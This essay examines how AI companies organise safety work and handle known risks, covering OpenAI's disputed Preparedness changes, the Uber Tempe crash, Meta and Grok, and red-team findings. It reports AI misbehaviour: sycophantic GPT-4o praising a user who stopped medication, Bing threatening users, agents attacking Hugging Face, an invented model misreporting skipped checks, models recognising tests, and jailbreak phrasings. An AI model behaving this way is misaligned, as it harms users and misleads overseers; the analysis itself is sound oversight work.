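OpenAI created its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models before release. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) lists the risks the team covered as persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that can copy or adapt themselves. The team changed leaders often. OpenAI moved its first leader, Aleksander Mądry, to another research job in July 2024, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left for healthcare work in early 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to lead Preparedness in February 2026.

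In mid-August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and Scandinaro had stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The newspaper linked the change to a "streamlining process" before a stock-market listing, and to Altman's request that staff drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a different reason: CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring safety, security, research and model development closer together.

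An OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier story and said the only change to the team was Scandinaro's departure as its head. TNW kept its original article below the denial in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. It also noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report as of August 18.

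The two accounts agree that specialists in each subject handle the work and that Scandinaro no longer leads it. They disagree about whether these specialists still form a team. OpenAI made its denial on the record, and its own employees could easily have contradicted it. But "team" is a loose word, and three leaders who share a boss might fit it. The *Financial Times* had sources inside the company, whose reliability readers can't judge. Other outlets repeated its story without adding witnesses, so they don't make it more credible.

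OpenAI's slowdown over cyber risk came in August, after the supposed disbanding, so someone was evidently still assessing that risk, and the assessment still affected a decision. The safest conclusion is that Preparedness lost its dedicated head and that the public does not know whether it lost anything else.

### One central team or specialists everywhere?

Former employees of xAI, Musk's AI company, told The Verge in February 2026 that its safety organisation was dead. Weeks earlier, xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale. Musk responded to the former employees' complaint by saying that safety is everyone's job. This is the extreme version of the respectable idea that people who build a system should also be responsible for making it safe.

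TNW gives the usual case for this arrangement. A central team can become a place where warnings go "to be filed rather than acted on", and its members may know less about a model than the people building it. A specialist who works with the builders can influence the design while it is still easy to change. Suppose Lark's developer plans to let the model install software without asking. A cyber specialist on the product team could object in the second week, when dropping the feature would take an afternoon. A separate reviewer might first hear about it a month before launch, when removing it would mean a delay and a dispute with the sales department.

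The specialist's closeness to the product is also a weakness. She has a reason to keep her objection mild if the head of the product sets her pay and wants to launch. Even a firm objection can fail, as it did at Thiokol before the Challenger launch.

A central team can report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. If the same members test each version of Lark, they also know why they set a threshold last year and which faults came back after a repair. They may notice risks that come from combining abilities. For example, one specialist might find that Lark is fairly good at breaking into networks, and another that it can work unsupervised for three days. Neither result looks alarming alone, but an attacker could use both abilities together.

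Central teams also make it clearer whom to hold responsible. TNW's concern is that no single team at OpenAI now has the whole picture, and it argues that under the old structure a named team "owned that call" when a model reached a critical threshold. This overstates the Preparedness team's role, because OpenAI's leadership decided whether to release a model and the team could be responsible only for the measurement.

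Independence on paper guarantees very little. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department and NASA's senior reviewers both had it, and neither prevented a disaster.

The two arrangements suit different functions. The people who advise on design and build safeguards should work closely with the product team, while the people who judge whether those safeguards are good enough should not report to anyone responsible for meeting the launch date. Banks separate these jobs similarly, with controls inside each business, a risk department that checks them, and auditors who check both. Separating them costs more because the company needs two sets of specialists, and a small developer may not be able to hire even one.

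Embedding safety staff in product groups also makes later cuts harder to see. Microsoft eliminated its team five months after the promise that the work would move into product groups, and reporters noticed because there was still a team to lay off. If twenty safety specialists each belong to a different product group, managers can reassign them to ordinary engineering one at a time without dissolving a team.

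### Looking past the organisation chart

A fair way to judge a reorganisation is to compare what each safety function had before with what it has afterwards. The most important things to compare are staff time, computing power, access to models, the reporting line, the power to delay a release and whether the function has a named owner.

Headcount can understate the loss when a company dissolves its safety team. Say Lark's developer breaks up its twenty-person safety team and moves everyone into product groups. Nobody loses a job, but each person now spends two days a week on safety instead of five. The company is left with the equivalent of eight full-time safety staff, the same as if it had laid off twelve. A proper count must also include people who leave for other reasons, such as the three dismissed researchers in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their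 jobs* and the official whose resignation is the subject of Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

To judge a safety team's computing power, you need to know both its share of the company's total and the amount it gets. If the safety share falls from 10 to 5 percent while the company's total triples, safety researchers have 50 percent more than before. That could still be too little if they have twice as many models to test.

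Evaluators may need access to versions from the middle of training, versions without the usual refusals, and records of what the model did during a test. With only the finished chatbot, they can miss a dangerous ability that a determined attacker would later bring out.

The reporting line shows who can settle a dispute, and it often affects the other resources. According to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), Brockman said on a Bloomberg podcast that he leaves the division of OpenAI's research compute to "Mark" and "Jakub", apparently Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If so, the executive who announced the merger of safety and research also helps decide how much computing power each gets. This could speed things up when he agrees with the safety staff, but they need someone else to appeal to when he doesn't.

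The best evidence that the power to delay is real is the date when someone last used it. The named owner of a function should be a person, with a deputy, because a function assigned to "the research organisation" can go undone for months before anybody feels responsible.

Outsiders can fill in very little of this comparison for OpenAI:

| | Superalignment, dissolved May 2024 | Preparedness, disputed change of July 2026 |
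|---|---|---|
| Staff time | No published figure before or after | No published figure; OpenAI says the team still exists |
| Computing power | 1 to 2 percent before, according to people who worked with the team; unknown after | Unknown |
| Access to models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reporting line | From Sutskever and Leike to Schulman | From Scandinaro to subject leaders under Jain |
| Power to delay a release | None known | Could inform a recommendation; leadership decides |
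| Named owner afterwards | Schulman, who left within three months | Jain; OpenAI's statement did not name the subject leaders |

OpenAI could fill most of the gaps without revealing anything useful to a competitor. For example, it could publish the number of full-time-equivalent staff in each safety function before and after the change. That would settle more of the argument about Preparedness than another statement about whether the team exists.

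### Do cuts cause incidents?

Nobody has shown that cutting a safety team led to more incidents at an AI company. Fewer checks could let more faults through, but that effect is hard to separate from everything else that changes when a company makes cuts.

The dates don't support a causal link between the end of OpenAI's Preparedness team and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though press coverage emphasized that both happened in the same month. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11 to 13, and the *Financial Times* dates the end of the team to the end of July, so the team's end can't have caused the attack. News of the merger of safety and research came out on July 10, one day before the attack began, and a new reporting line is very unlikely to have changed how anyone ran a test that quickly. If the agents had been misbehaving for months, as TNW reports, the July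 changes are an even less likely cause.

The earlier losses, such as Superalignment and the departures of 2024, came early enough to matter. But to blame those losses, an investigator would have to identify a check that those people would have run and that nobody ran in 2026.

An incident can also cause a reorganisation. Brockman said the Hugging Face attack was the reason for a "very painful" reset of many internal processes. Incidents and reorganisations at OpenAI would have occurred close together in the summer of 2026 even if every reorganisation had been an attempt to prevent the next incident.

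Growth also makes simple incident counts misleading. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026. If use of its models grew at the same rate and safety did not change, incidents would rise by two-thirds. More capable models can also do more damage per mistake, which further raises the count of serious incidents.

Competition may be the hardest problem, because it can cause both the cut and the incidents. A company rushing to launch before a rival may move safety staff to product work, shorten its tests and release a model with more faults. The cut would then come before the incidents without causing them, and restoring the team might achieve little while the company was still rushing. The vice-president's remarks to Microsoft's ethics team describe this kind of pressure.

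Incident counts also depend on how the incidents are collected. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports. One entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), classifies the disputed disbanding itself as an "incident or hazard". A researcher who used the monitor to test whether cuts lead to incidents could therefore count a cut as its own consequence. Famous companies also attract more reporters, especially after losing a safety team, so their incidents may be more likely to be recorded.

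Inside the company, the bias can go the other way, because a developer records only the incidents its staff detect. Suppose Lark causes 100 incidents a year and the safety team catches 90 percent of them, so the company records 90. After a cut, Lark causes 150 a year and the remaining staff catch 45 percent, so the company records about 68. Recorded incidents have fallen by a quarter even though actual incidents have risen by half.

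To measure the effect of a cut, a study would need incident counts from people outside the company, using the same definition before and after, and would have to divide them by how much people used the models. It would also need similar companies that made no cut. Suppose one developer cuts its team and goes from two serious incidents per billion conversations to five, while a comparable developer keeps its team and goes from two to four. The estimated effect of the cut is one incident per billion conversations, because the other two additional incidents would probably have happened anyway. This estimate is valid only if the two companies' incident rates would have changed by the same amount without the cut, which would not be true if the first company cut its team because it was about to rush a launch.

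There may also be too few cases to detect an effect. If usage stays level and incidents occur independently of one another, a study needs about 70 serious incidents in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in their rate at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each company had three incidents in the year before a cut and six in the year after, the study would need eight companies. Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are only four, and they cut very different teams over four years in which the technology changed enormously.

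A single incident can still be good evidence if investigators trace it closely enough. With the *Scorpion*, they could ask whether the work left out of its overhaul would have found the fault. For an AI model, they would need to know which check should have caught the problem, who used to run it, when that person stopped, and whether anyone else had taken it on. The departure of the engineer who should have received Lark's alerts would be a cause of the second failure even if there were no other cases to compare. No public investigation has yet traced an incident in this way to the loss of any of the dissolved teams.

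## When a company knows of a risk, how does it come to do nothing?

A company can keep its whole safety staff, hear from them about a danger, and still do nothing. Critics usually say such a company ignored the risk, but that can mean three different things. The warning may never have reached anyone with the authority to act. It may have reached such a person, who understood it and decided going ahead was worth the danger. Or that person may have considered the warning but underestimated the danger. OpenAI has admitted to a misjudgement over an update to its GPT-4o model, which it released in April 2025 although some testers had found the model's manner slightly off.

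A list of recipients will usually show whether a warning arrived. It is much harder to tell whether a decision-maker knowingly accepted a risk or misjudged it, because that depends on what they believed at the time. Suppose Lark's release manager hears that a fault could let intruders into customers' networks, and launches anyway. If she wrote down a 5 percent chance of a break-in and that was roughly correct, she accepted the risk. If she wrote that a break-in was practically impossible, she misjudged it. If she wrote nothing, outsiders can't tell which she did. After a break-in, she has every reason to say she misjudged the risk, because that sounds better than admitting she took it knowingly.

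### The test car in Tempe

The fullest public record of a company mishandling known risks in an AI system comes from a self-driving car crash. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Twenty months later, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the last six seconds before impact from the car's data.

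The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. With each new label it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

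With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software predicted a collision. It then held off braking for one second because Uber had designed it to pause, both to prevent violent stops for false alarms and to give the human operator time to take over. But it did not alert the operator when the pause began. By the end of that second, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

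The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed these three failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

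### How the safeguards came off

Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber fixed the incompatibility before it resumed testing in December 2018, by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority.

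Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried a second person, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the note-taking simpler and that having one person per car let it run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber could have checked on its lone operators, since every car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Under Uber's rules, using a phone while operating a car was a dismissal offence, but nine of the 18 only had to retrain.

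These decisions were more dangerous together than any one was alone. As a rough illustration, if an operator looks away a third of the time, as Vasquez did, a second person is equally distracted but at unrelated moments, and emergency braking fails to prevent a crash in 3 cases out of 20, then all three safeguards fail together about 1 time in 60. With the operator alone, the figure is 1 in 3, twenty times higher. Real safeguards are less independent (two bored people in a car may distract each other), so the true increase was probably smaller.

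Nobody at Uber was responsible for making this calculation. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also handled the safety manager's duties but had no experience in safety management.

Uber's decisions therefore don't all fit the same description. Switching off Volvo's braking looks like a risk that Uber knowingly accepted, since its engineers knew what they were disabling and had a technical reason. Removing the second person looks more like a misjudgement, because the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency. The danger of combining the two may never have reached a decision-maker. Uber did know that people jaywalk. It used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered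 them. But Uber didn't apply this knowledge when it designed the software.

### An email five days earlier

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, put several of these problems together in an 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* made the email public nine months later. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that Uber rarely dismissed operators for repeated infractions (Corbett, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, 2018). He also asked Uber to put a second person back in every car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018).

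Some of Miller's numbers are hard to reconcile with Uber's records. He claimed that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, or about 14 times that month. The records that the NTSB examined list 37 crashes and incidents over about 19 months, roughly two a month, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Those records cover only cars that were driving themselves, so Miller may also have been counting damage to cars under manual control. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also claimed that the cars hit something every 15,000 miles and that operators had to take over every one to three miles. Gizmodo reports that The Information corroborated the email's assertions with 20 current and former employees, but this supports his general account more than any exact rate.

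Miller resigned three days after sending the email. None of its recipients had answered him, according to a colleague cited in Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*, but Gizmodo reports that his superior told him the team would look into it. Uber declined to discuss the email and said it was focused on returning to the road safely.

This warning reached people with the authority to act on it, but the public record doesn't show whether any of them weighed it. They had only five days before the crash, and hindsight makes a departing manager's complaint look more urgent than it may have seemed among many other emails. But the remedy he proposed required no new technology. Uber had put two people in each car until a few months earlier, and it did so again after the crash.

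The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

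### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

Meta had written down what it found acceptable, whereas investigators had to infer this about Uber's managers. In August 2025 Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, more than 200 pages of internal rules about what Meta's chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. Under the rules, a reply could be acceptable without being ideal. Salon (2025) quotes a sample reply, marked as acceptable, in which the chatbot admires an eight-year-old's body.

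Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romance with children after Reuters asked about them, calling their inclusion an error. In a letter to the company, US Senator Edward Markey called the error inexplicable and repeated an earlier demand that Meta keep minors away from its chatbots altogether.

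"Error" could describe two different failures. Somebody who approves 200 pages at once may never have read the entry on children, in which case a decision-maker signed the document without learning of the risk. Or the reviewers may have read the entry and thought it harmless. The entry itself is hard to explain as a pure slip, because somebody had to imagine a child of a particular age, write a reply and mark it as acceptable. At least one person at Meta had therefore thought about the situation, though perhaps nobody senior.

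In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in its lawsuit against Meta. The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved minors' access to Meta's chatbot companions despite safety staff's warnings in 2024 that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. Meta responded that the state had quoted selectively and that the documents showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

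If New Mexico's account is right, the warning reached the top of the company, and it is unclear whether Zuckerberg accepted the risk or underestimated it. If Meta's account is right, he set a limit, but his instruction didn't make it into the company's rules. A jury found against Meta in March 2026, but the verdict doesn't settle which account is right because the case was mostly about the exploitation of children on Meta's social networks.

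### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, including minors, to show them in underwear or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group is a critic of the company, and its estimate depends on judgements about what counts as sexualised and how old someone looks.

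xAI had public notice of the danger well before then. In August 2025 The Verge reported that Grok's new video tool had produced topless footage of the singer Taylor Swift for a reporter who hadn't asked for nudity. There is also some evidence of warnings from inside. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that safety staff at X had repeatedly told managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and no investigator has published the messages or the managers' replies.

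On January 9, 2026, X limited the image tool to paying subscribers. Within a week it said it had blocked Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, but most critics were making a broader complaint. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations that month.

xAI fixed the problem quickly, which weakens any claim that it had no feasible remedy in December. The Verge's article makes it hard to believe that nobody with authority had heard of the problem, so xAI's managers most likely either accepted the risk or misjudged it. Musk had long complained about excessive restrictions on chatbots, which is consistent with accepting the risk deliberately. But he might have expected only a few embarrassing pictures of celebrities and been wrong about the scale. We would need a record from before the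 launch to tell which happened.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated monitoring flagged conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided not to. OpenAI said the conversations had not met its standard for reporting to police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

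In this case, people with authority received the warning, considered it and applied a written rule. The rule set a threshold for reporting users to the police, and some threshold is necessary to protect the privacy of users who won't attack anyone. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent conversations, and two of the account holders go on to attack someone. Reporting every account would give the police the private conversations of 9,998 people who were writing fiction, venting or fantasising.

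A rule of reporting only imminent risks would tend to miss anyone who planned slowly, because a person still months away from an attack poses no imminent risk when a monitor flags the conversation. After the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now report the attacker's account. It had also discovered that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

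OpenAI's revised rule suggests that it had misjudged where to set the threshold, though the company was also judging in hindsight when it rewrote the rule after the massacre. Whether its leaders misjudged this particular user depends on conversations that OpenAI has not published. The family of a girl wounded at the school sued the company in British Columbia in March 2026, but their claims about what OpenAI knew are allegations.

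### What a risk acceptance should record

In all four cases, outsiders have had to guess what the decision-makers believed. A proper risk acceptance removes most of this guesswork if it has five parts.

The record should state the risk as an event that could happen to someone. "Operator distraction" is only a topic, so nobody can say how likely it is. The record should then give the evidence for and against, an estimate of the probability, and the objections of anyone who disagreed. The decider should be a named person who answers for the harm as well as the benefit, which rules out a manager whose only target is the launch date. Permission should lapse on the expiry date unless the decider signs again. Finally, the record should name events that would reopen the decision before that date, and these have to be events that somebody will notice. For the Tumbler Ridge account, one such event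 would have been the user's return under a new account, but only if OpenAI had a way to detect it.

Uber's decision to remove the second person from its cars is the easiest one to test this on, because the NTSB documented so much of what surrounded it. An acceptance from October 2017 might have looked like this:

| Part | What Uber could have recorded |
|---|---|
| Risk | A lone operator stops watching, a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, and the car hits her at up to 45 mph because Volvo's braking is off and Uber's software won't brake hard in time |
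| Evidence | Research showing that people are poor at watching reliable machines; phone violations found since April; operators' encounters with jaywalkers; the absence of regular camera checks |
| Decider | The head of the self-driving unit, by name, with any objections attached |
| Expiry date | January 31, 2018, after which every car carries two people unless he signs again |
| Reopening events | An operator caught using a phone; a car that leaves the road; damage above an agreed rate |

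Whoever filled in the first row would have had to describe the operator, the braking and the pedestrian in one sentence, which no one's job at Uber required. By the end of January, the head of the unit would have had to look at the latest phone violations before renewing his permission. Miller's email also described a car that had driven along a sidewalk, which he said Uber had essentially ignored until he spoke up. Under this record, Uber would have had to reopen the decision after that incident without Miller having to persuade anyone.

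In March 2018, cars with one operator stayed on the road by default, and somebody had to act on Miller's email to remove them. The larger effect of an expiry date would have been to take the cars off the road unless somebody signed to keep them there, even if executives never answered the email.

Even with these measures, Herzberg might still have died. The head of the unit might have signed the quarterly form again in January without reading it, and a second person in the car might have been looking at the laptop. But the NTSB would have had a dated document showing what he knew and how likely he thought a death was, and it could have said whether Uber had knowingly taken the risk or made a mistake.

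## What should happen to a red-team finding, and where does it get lost?

Robbie Miller's email went to seven people at Uber, but none of them was required to act on it. Developers should handle red-team findings better, because they ask for them and can decide in advance who will deal with them. The process has nine steps, and a finding can get lost at any of them: report, reproduction, severity rating, assignment to an owner, decision, fix, retest, closure and a permanent regression test.

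### From report to regression test

A tester who finds the odd phrasing that gets Lark to write working intrusion code should report the exact prompt, Lark's full reply, the model version, and any tools or standing instructions it had at the time. Developers often bring in testers too late for a report to matter. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* article reporting that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Testers who start a week before launch would miss such a capability, and the company would have to weigh anything they did find against a launch date it had already announced.

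Next, an engineer tries to reproduce the fault. Lark's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a real fault may not appear on the second try. If the phrasing works with probability *q*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a red-team prompt works one time in twenty, five attempts will all fail 77 percent of the time, and it takes 59 attempts to bring that below 5 percent. An engineer who tries the prompt five times will therefore usually write "cannot reproduce" and discard a real finding, even though an attacker with a script can try it thousands of times.

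The company uses the severity rating to decide how quickly to act. Ordinary software security has a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10, but it suits flaws in code better than a chatbot's habit of agreeing with people. A developer without its own scale for such habits tends to rank findings by how hard the tester argues.

The finding then needs an owner, a named person who has to get it fixed by a certain date. The intrusion phrasing could belong to the team that trained Lark, the team that runs its filters, or the product team that gave it tools, and each can reasonably believe that one of the others is responsible. The owner takes the finding to whoever holds the decision rights for the release. That person can order a fix, restrict a feature, delay the launch or sign a risk acceptance. If nobody decides before the launch date, Lark launches with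 the fault.

The quickest fix is to block the exact phrasing the tester used, but Lark will still write intrusion code whenever it fails to recognise that a request is asking for it. A tester who changes two words gets the code again. Someone other than the engineer who made the fix should therefore retest it with fresh variants, and the finding should be closed only if it passes. Retests are easy to drop because they come last, when time has usually run out.

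Once the finding is closed, the phrasing and its variants should join a set of regression tests that every later version of Lark has to pass. OpenAI describes doing this for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. It checked the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier testing periods, then ran new automated attacks to see whether the improvements held. The new attacks are necessary because a model can learn to refuse the old prompts without becoming any safer. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's measurement methods, the company tracks reproducible failures through training and deployment to catch problems that come back. The same summary reports that OpenAI's newer and more capable models more often recognise that they are being tested, which makes any retest harder to interpret. A model may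 pass because its behaviour has been fixed or only because it recognised the test.

### A log of five findings

Here is an invented log from Lark's developer, as it stands on day 60. Lark went on sale on day 30.

| Finding | Severity | Reported | Fixed | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An odd phrasing produces working intrusion code | Critical | Day 2 | Day 6 | Failed, day 8 |
| Replies reveal another customer's file names | High | Day 5 | Day 14 | Passed, day 16 |
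| Lark claims to have run checks that it skipped | High | Day 8 | Day 29 | Failed, day 33 |
| Lark turns rude in long conversations | Medium | Day 12 | Day 47 | Passed, day 50 |
| Lark praises users for stopping their medication | None given | Day 26 | Not fixed | None |

Only one of the five findings, the file-name leak, had been fixed and passed a retest before release, so the share closed was 20 percent. A manager who wanted a better figure could report the share fixed, which was three of five, or 60 percent.

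The median time to fix has a similar problem, because a company that counts only completed fixes can lower it by leaving the hard findings open. The four completed fixes took 4, 9, 21 and 35 days, so their median is 15. This excludes the medication finding, which has been open for 34 days. Including it raises the median to 21 days, however long that fix takes.

Two of the four retested findings came back, a return rate of 50 percent. One of these retests took place three days after launch, when customers were already relying on Lark's account of its own work. The intrusion phrasing is the worse case, because the developer knew on day 8 that the fix had failed and had 22 days left to try another.

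### Bing and Copilot Designer

In two older cases at Microsoft, findings stalled at several of these steps. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited number of users on February 7, 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it threatened them or insisted it was in love. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could push the chatbot away from its intended tone, and on February 17 it capped conversations at five turns.

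As early as November 2022, at least one user of a trial version had complained on Microsoft's own support forum that the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was misbehaving. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had warned Microsoft not to rush the release without more training. Nobody has shown that the forum post reached the people who ran the launch, and it may be that no one was responsible for handling it. The cap on turns was a sensible way to contain the problem because it worked within ten days of launch, but it didn't change the model.

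Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, had more trouble getting an answer. In December 2023, while testing in his own time, he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. By his account, Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which didn't reply. When he published an open letter, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. Microsoft said his technique did not get past the filters in its own products.

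Jones kept testing, and in March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. He told CNBC that the prompt "pro-choice" alone produced demons and violent scenes. Within days Microsoft had blocked that prompt and the misspelling "pro choce", but CNBC found that "car accident" still produced pools of blood and disfigured bodies. Microsoft had patched the examples in the news, whereas Jones had asked it to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards or to label it as unsuitable for children.

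### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. The main source is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is more candid than most. In it, the company admits to a wrong decision.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

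A small invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a bad one. Let an honest reply score 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering reply 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight *w* and quality has the rest, training favours flattery when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w$$

which is true for any *w* above one third. Suppose that two proposed changes each add 0.2 to the weight of approval, starting from zero. An engineer who tests either change alone will see honest replies win. With both, *w* is 0.4 and flattery wins.

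Nobody caught this before launch, although OpenAI ran several kinds of check. Its offline evaluations, which test the model's personality and its answers to standard questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. But A/B tests measure reactions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also used that kind of evidence to train the model, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally pass.

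The OpenAI evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for its models prohibited flattery.

The remaining check was by expert testers, who talk to each new model at length in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to the post-mortem, they were concerned with tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In November 2025, *The New York Times* reported a different account from employees, who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had opened an internal discussion channel about sycophancy before the release.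 If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific finding than it admitted to. Either way, no one ran a test to check the testers' concerns.

OpenAI then had to choose between its testers' judgment and its test results, and it launched because the users who tried the model had liked it. In the post-mortem, OpenAI calls this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows the post-mortem's title, Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode to be overruling its testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. The post-mortem doesn't name who made the decision, and Georgetown Law lists that among its open questions.

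The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. One user reported that ChatGPT had praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. Another said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

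The recovery was quick, but OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the rollback did not help anyone who had followed bad advice over the weekend.

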